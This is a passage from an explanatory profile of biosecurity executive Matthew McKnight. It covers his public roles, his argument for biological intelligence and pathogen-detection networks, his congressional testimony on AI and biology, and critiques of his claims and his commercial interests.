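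The funding round also casts doubt on the $1 billion label. At that valuation, $60 million would buy only about 6% of the company, which is hard to reconcile with the statement by Kanders's lawyers that Kanders acquired the business. There is no sign that Perimeter has since raised more money at a much higher valuation, though it could have. No filing or report found supports the label, and it was almost certainly wrong when the company launched.

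## What public roles has he held, and what has he argued about biology and AI?

McKnight has sat on a Massachusetts state commission, held a fellowship at Harvard and testified before Congress. He has mainly argued in public that biology is getting easier to engineer, that AI is speeding this up, and that governments still have no permanent system for spotting biological threats. He has no recorded position on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) or on regulating AI models.

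### Roles outside his companies

McKnight's first public role was on a Massachusetts citizens' commission created to consider amendments to the US Constitution on campaign spending and the rights of corporations. In 2018, 71% of those who voted on a ballot question approved the law creating the commission. McKnight applied on 7 March 2019. He wrote that he had sworn to defend the Constitution when he joined the Marines, and called the role of money in politics "an adversary we must address". He listed himself as unenrolled, which in Massachusetts means he belonged to no party.

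The Massachusetts Citizens Commission (2019) lists McKnight in its first report as one of three members Governor Charles Baker appointed. The commission first met on 3 May 2019, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.4908*. By December its members agreed that the Constitution needed amending but had not chosen the wording. They agreed more about limiting money in elections than about taking other constitutional rights away from corporations. It isn't clear what McKnight, a corporate executive himself, thought about that, or whether he stayed until the final report, which the commission planned for June 2020.

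The Belfer Center lists him as a fellow in its Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program but gives no dates. Its biography describes him as the head of biosecurity at Ginkgo, so he was probably a fellow between 2022 and the sale of the unit in April 2026. He may still be one, though the entry doesn't mention Perimeter. Nothing found connects him with the programme's July 2025 report on biotechnology. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), another Belfer Center programme's long report on biological threats, doesn't list him as a contributor either.

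His most prominent appearance was on 17 December 2025, when he testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations at a hearing titled "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology". The date and title come from a fellow witness's statement, *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (2025). The committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* quotes only a "Mr. McKnight", but there is little doubt that this is Matthew McKnight. The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* lists Matthew McKnight of Ginkgo Biosecurity as a witness at one hearing. In a 2026 Bloomberg TV clip on Dailymotion, the head of Perimeter also said that Congress had asked him to testify in December on AI and biosecurity.

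He has no known company board seats, and his only known government advisory post is his earlier one at the State Department. His 2019 résumé lists a board seat at the Leadership Institute at Harvard College from his student years and describes him as an active angel investor, someone who puts personal money into young companies.

### From a "global immune system" to national security

McKnight's early interviews were mostly about public health. In August 2021 he appeared as Ginkgo's chief commercial officer on the podcast The Political Life, in an episode titled *Programming Cells at Ginkgo Bioworks, COVID, and the Future of Biosecurity*. The episode's description covers Ginkgo's work on COVID-19 testing, vaccines and treatments.

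In May 2023, McKnight told World Climate Summit that Ginkgo wanted to help build a "global immune system". He said that breakdowns in trust between citizens and institutions, and between countries, had made the pandemic much worse, and that monitoring should therefore produce "trusted sources of truth about the biological world". He wanted baseline records of what is normally present in a place, so that anything unusual would stand out. He was interested in sampling soil, water and air as well as wastewater, and in using mosquitoes as a network of sensors for infectious disease, but he didn't mention AI.

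The language then moved toward defence. *Developing a national security framework for tracking and detecting biological risks*, an undated post from his unit, Ginkgo Biosecurity, argued that governments should stop treating biological threats as a matter for health agencies alone. It said the pandemic had politicised those agencies and that their funding tended to run out once a crisis passed. It also borrowed a deterrence argument from the Pentagon, that an attack looks less attractive if the target is likely to detect it quickly and contain it.

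In October 2024, McKnight spoke on NatSec Matters' *Biosecurity* (2024) about "weaponized cell engineering" and the need for a worldwide early-detection system. Schenker's *Interview Of The Week*, an undated piece from McKnight's years at Ginkgo, quotes him as saying that industry should treat biological threats as seriously as cyberattacks because biological threats can disrupt supply chains, operations and workforces.

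He also took up the term BIOINT, short for biological intelligence. It means collecting and analysing biological data as a branch of intelligence work, as agencies already do with intercepted signals and satellite images. He discussed it on the podcast Burn Bag while at Ginkgo. Ginkgo Biosecurity's *A new paradigm in biosecurity* makes the case with a story from the early Cold War. Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, told American security leaders that aerial photography might be the best single tool for learning what was happening behind the Iron Curtain. An intelligence industry later grew out of such images, and the paper argues that genetic sequencing should be the basis of another.

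In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, a speaker from outside McKnight's companies also called for BIOINT and made the same comparison with the Iron Curtain.

McKnight's proposal changed less than his reasons for it. He already wanted permanent sampling and baselines in 2023, and he was calling the network a "global biological radar" when Ginkgo's biosecurity unit was still named Concentric. The Burn Bag episode is undated, so he may also have been talking about BIOINT before 2024. The clearest changes are that he put less emphasis on trust and fair access to testing, and more on deliberate attack and, later, AI.

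### What he says about AI

AI was a main subject for McKnight by the December 2025 hearing. Representative Diana Harshbarger asked whether any early signs could reveal that someone had used AI to misuse biology. McKnight answered that his unit sequences DNA from samples taken at airports and in communities, then uses machine learning tools to identify the pathogens and flag anything unfamiliar. One tool, which his unit developed with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, scores a sequence for signs of genetic engineering.

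When Representative Dan Crenshaw asked about good uses of AI, McKnight replied that the design tools that help scientists create new proteins and medicines can be "turned around" to interpret samples. He said the next step was to use AI to work out a sequence's function. This matters because a laboratory may be able to read an unfamiliar stretch of DNA without knowing what it does, and so without knowing whether it is dangerous.

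He tied this to the weakness of select agent lists, the official lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, at a time of what he called an "incredible diversity of threats". His point is fair, because a newly designed pathogen may not be on any list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the Federal Select Agent Program is the only overarching federal scheme for biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, and it covers only certain agents and toxins.

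In the 2026 Bloomberg clip he described the convergence of AI and biology as "the acceleration of the frontier", then talked about hiring people who can adapt drug-design tools to security work. He told Exiger much the same thing that year. In these statements he describes AI as making biology easier to engineer and helping defenders to read samples. He doesn't appear to have publicly estimated how much AI helps an attacker, or said which kinds of AI system worry him most.

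Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, is more sceptical about the first of these. Legis1 reported that in June 2026 she called biology complex and said that innovation was still the domain of human beings. It also noted that AI was already being used to design DNA sequences and run laboratory experiments with little human involvement. Doudna's remark was about innovation, but someone who wants to do harm may only need help with methods that experts already know.

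McKnight is listed as chief executive of Perimeter among the signatories of a 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The list is on what looks like a test copy of the letter's website, so the final list could differ. In the text GEN printed as *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, the signatories wrote that AI systems now beat PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They conceded that the evidence on what this means for present-day threats is "genuinely mixed", but thought the trend was hard to dispute.

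The letter is also the closest he has come to taking a position on regulation. Its signatories want Congress to require companies that make custom DNA to screen orders and keep records of them. Many of the largest suppliers already do this voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that doesn't. According to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*, a bill that passed the House Science Committee in April 2025 dealt only with voluntary standards. The letter's proposed rule would apply to DNA suppliers, not AI developers, so his support for it doesn't show what he thinks about controls on AI models.

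McKnight has made no known statement on alignment or on whether governments should license, test or restrict such models. His written testimony for the December 2025 hearing, which has not been found, would be the most likely place for a view on regulation. Others in his field have been more explicit. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argued that voluntary safeguards on AI are not enough and that there should be clear triggers for action before a crisis.

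### Does biology lack a warning system?

According to Exiger's 2026 summary, McKnight then argues that the United States has satellites to detect missiles, a global network to monitor nuclear activity, and decades of investment in intercepting signals and analysing images, but nothing equivalent for biology. He called the planet's biological information "the last high-fidelity information resource humans haven't organized".

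Taken literally, this is wrong. The CDC monitors wastewater around the country and samples arriving air travellers, and McKnight's own unit had worked on the airport programme since 2021. In November 2026, Kaufman (2026) described in *Transcript* how a newer system, the pandemic early-warning project SecureBio Detection, which he leads, had grown from a concept into a running system. At the December 2025 hearing, Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, blamed the Trump administration, which she said had "decimated" the country's existing tools for pandemic preparedness (Clarke, 2025, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). If she is right, restoring those tools may be more urgent than building a new network.

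McKnight's claim is better supported as one about the quality of the country's warning system. *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, from the think tank IFP, argues that existing methods identify only known pathogens and would miss a new one. IFP wants the government to pair AI with metagenomic sequencing, which could detect it. rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* says that the CDC's airport programme uploads data without the flight or airport of origin, which an analyst would need to trace an outbreak. The United States therefore has a warning system, but it has gaps and was built mainly to track familiar diseases.

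According to Exiger's paraphrase, McKnight considers COVID-19's unresolved origin the worst American intelligence failure since 1941. The comparison is with Pearl Harbor, where radar detected the approaching aircraft but nobody acted on the warning. He argues that nobody had built an equivalent detection system for COVID-19, so the data that could have established its origin never existed.

The ranking is hard to defend or refute. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, far more than the September 2001 attacks, but that makes it the worst *intelligence* failure only if better intelligence would have prevented many of the deaths. Knowing the virus's origin would not have prevented many deaths by itself.

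Exiger's claim that a radar would have settled the origin "conclusively" is also doubtful. The useful samples would have had to come from in and around Wuhan in late 2019, and an American network could have taken them only with China's permission or in secret. Early samples might have shown when and where the virus was spreading, but not necessarily how the first person caught it. A tool that detects genetic engineering would not settle the origin either, because a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory that is studying it.

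In the nearer term, he worries about what he calls gray-war use: small, deniable biological attacks, mixed with disinformation, that impose economic costs but are not serious enough to provoke open retaliation. He argues that without baseline data it is practically impossible to identify the attacker.

Other specialists share part of this concern. In April 2026, CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported on a biological threats workshop and described a widespread expectation that an attacker would use biological agents covertly, which makes timely detection and attribution central to deterrence. A baseline can show that a pathogen is new to a place, and sequencing may suggest that someone altered it, but identifying the attacker would still take other evidence, such as intercepted messages or human sources. Exiger's summary gives no confirmed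 example of such an attack, so it's hard to judge how likely one is.

### Data, analysis or decisions?

Kathleen McMahon thinks the main shortage is in analysis. She is co-founder and chief executive of Valthos, a biodefence software company in New York, and used to run Palantir's life sciences business. In an interview on 4 June 2025, she argued that the United States already collects a good deal of sequence data from wastewater and the environment but can't interpret enough of it, so better models and software would do more good than more samples. This account comes from TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Ex-Palantir life sciences lead Kathleen McMahon on the rising bioterrorism threat* (2025). Her exact words on the point have not been found.

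McMahon and McKnight disagree less than this suggests. She also wants laboratories to sequence everything in a sample instead of testing for a list of known pathogens, and he told Congress that his unit was using AI to interpret what it found. She was talking about data in the United States, while much of his network is abroad, where getting samples taken and shared is a real problem that better software can't solve. Casandra Philipson, then a colleague of his at Ginkgo Biosecurity, said in Axios' *Don't fear AI-driven "biosurveillance," experts say* (2024) that poorer countries may need money and other incentives to take part. Axios added that governments may hide bad news for fear of the cost, since South Africa lost tourists after it reported a new COVID-19 variant in 2021.

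McMahon probably has the stronger case about how to spend additional money in the United States, and McKnight about places with little monitoring. Both have a commercial interest. Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI backs a new venture trying to thwart AI bio attacks* reported that Valthos had raised $30 million and that its software combines data from existing sources, including air and wastewater monitoring.

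A third view is that data and analysis help little unless somebody acts on them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) warns against repeating earlier efforts that "focused only on alerting rather than on action". The centre wants governments to write response plans, train staff and set rules for making decisions without waiting until the new technology is in use.

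McKnight's own comparison to Pearl Harbor supports this objection, because the radar there worked but made no difference. He has partly answered it. In 2023 he said that the developers of new monitoring methods should also work out how to respond to the results, and that agencies should plan together before an emergency. According to the Exiger summary, he wants data to reach an analyst or a supply-chain manager in time for them to act on it. But he has said much more about collecting signals than about who should respond to them and how.

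His emphasis on intelligence may also make collection harder. The experts Axios interviewed thought that even the word "biosurveillance" would put people off, and some preferred "biosafety" or "bio transparency". "Biological intelligence" is unlikely to be more reassuring. The CDC's airport swabs depend on volunteers, and monitoring abroad depends on governments that may not want to supply data to American spies. McKnight stressed the importance of this kind of trust in 2023. But Hirsh Jain of Palantir told Axios that the Pentagon has well-established ways to share sensitive intelligence with partner countries and nothing similar for biological data. Treating the data as intelligence could help allies exchange it, even if it makes the public more suspicious.

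### His interest in the remedy

McKnight has a commercial interest in what he recommends. His answer to Harshbarger's question largely described his unit's product, and ten weeks later Ginkgo signed the agreement to sell the unit. Perimeter is also well placed to win work on the CDC's proposed biothreat radar.

The turn to national security also suited the business, as school testing was ending and the unit needed new customers. In one post, Ginkgo Biosecurity wrote that biosecurity was "likely to enjoy more regularly appropriated funding" as part of national defence, and presented its own bioradar as essential to national security.

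McKnight was an intelligence officer long before he sold biosurveillance, so he may well have seen biology as an intelligence problem without any commercial reason. The workshop at Livermore and the think tanks reached similar conclusions about the need for better detection. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues open their chapter on detection with the failures of existing monitoring during COVID-19, and their chapter on attribution with its value as a deterrent. These sources support better detection in general, but they don't show that a government should buy a permanent network from Perimeter rather than improve the CDC's programmes or pay for better analysis. McKnight has a commercial interest in that choice, and he has not published a comparison of the costs and benefits.
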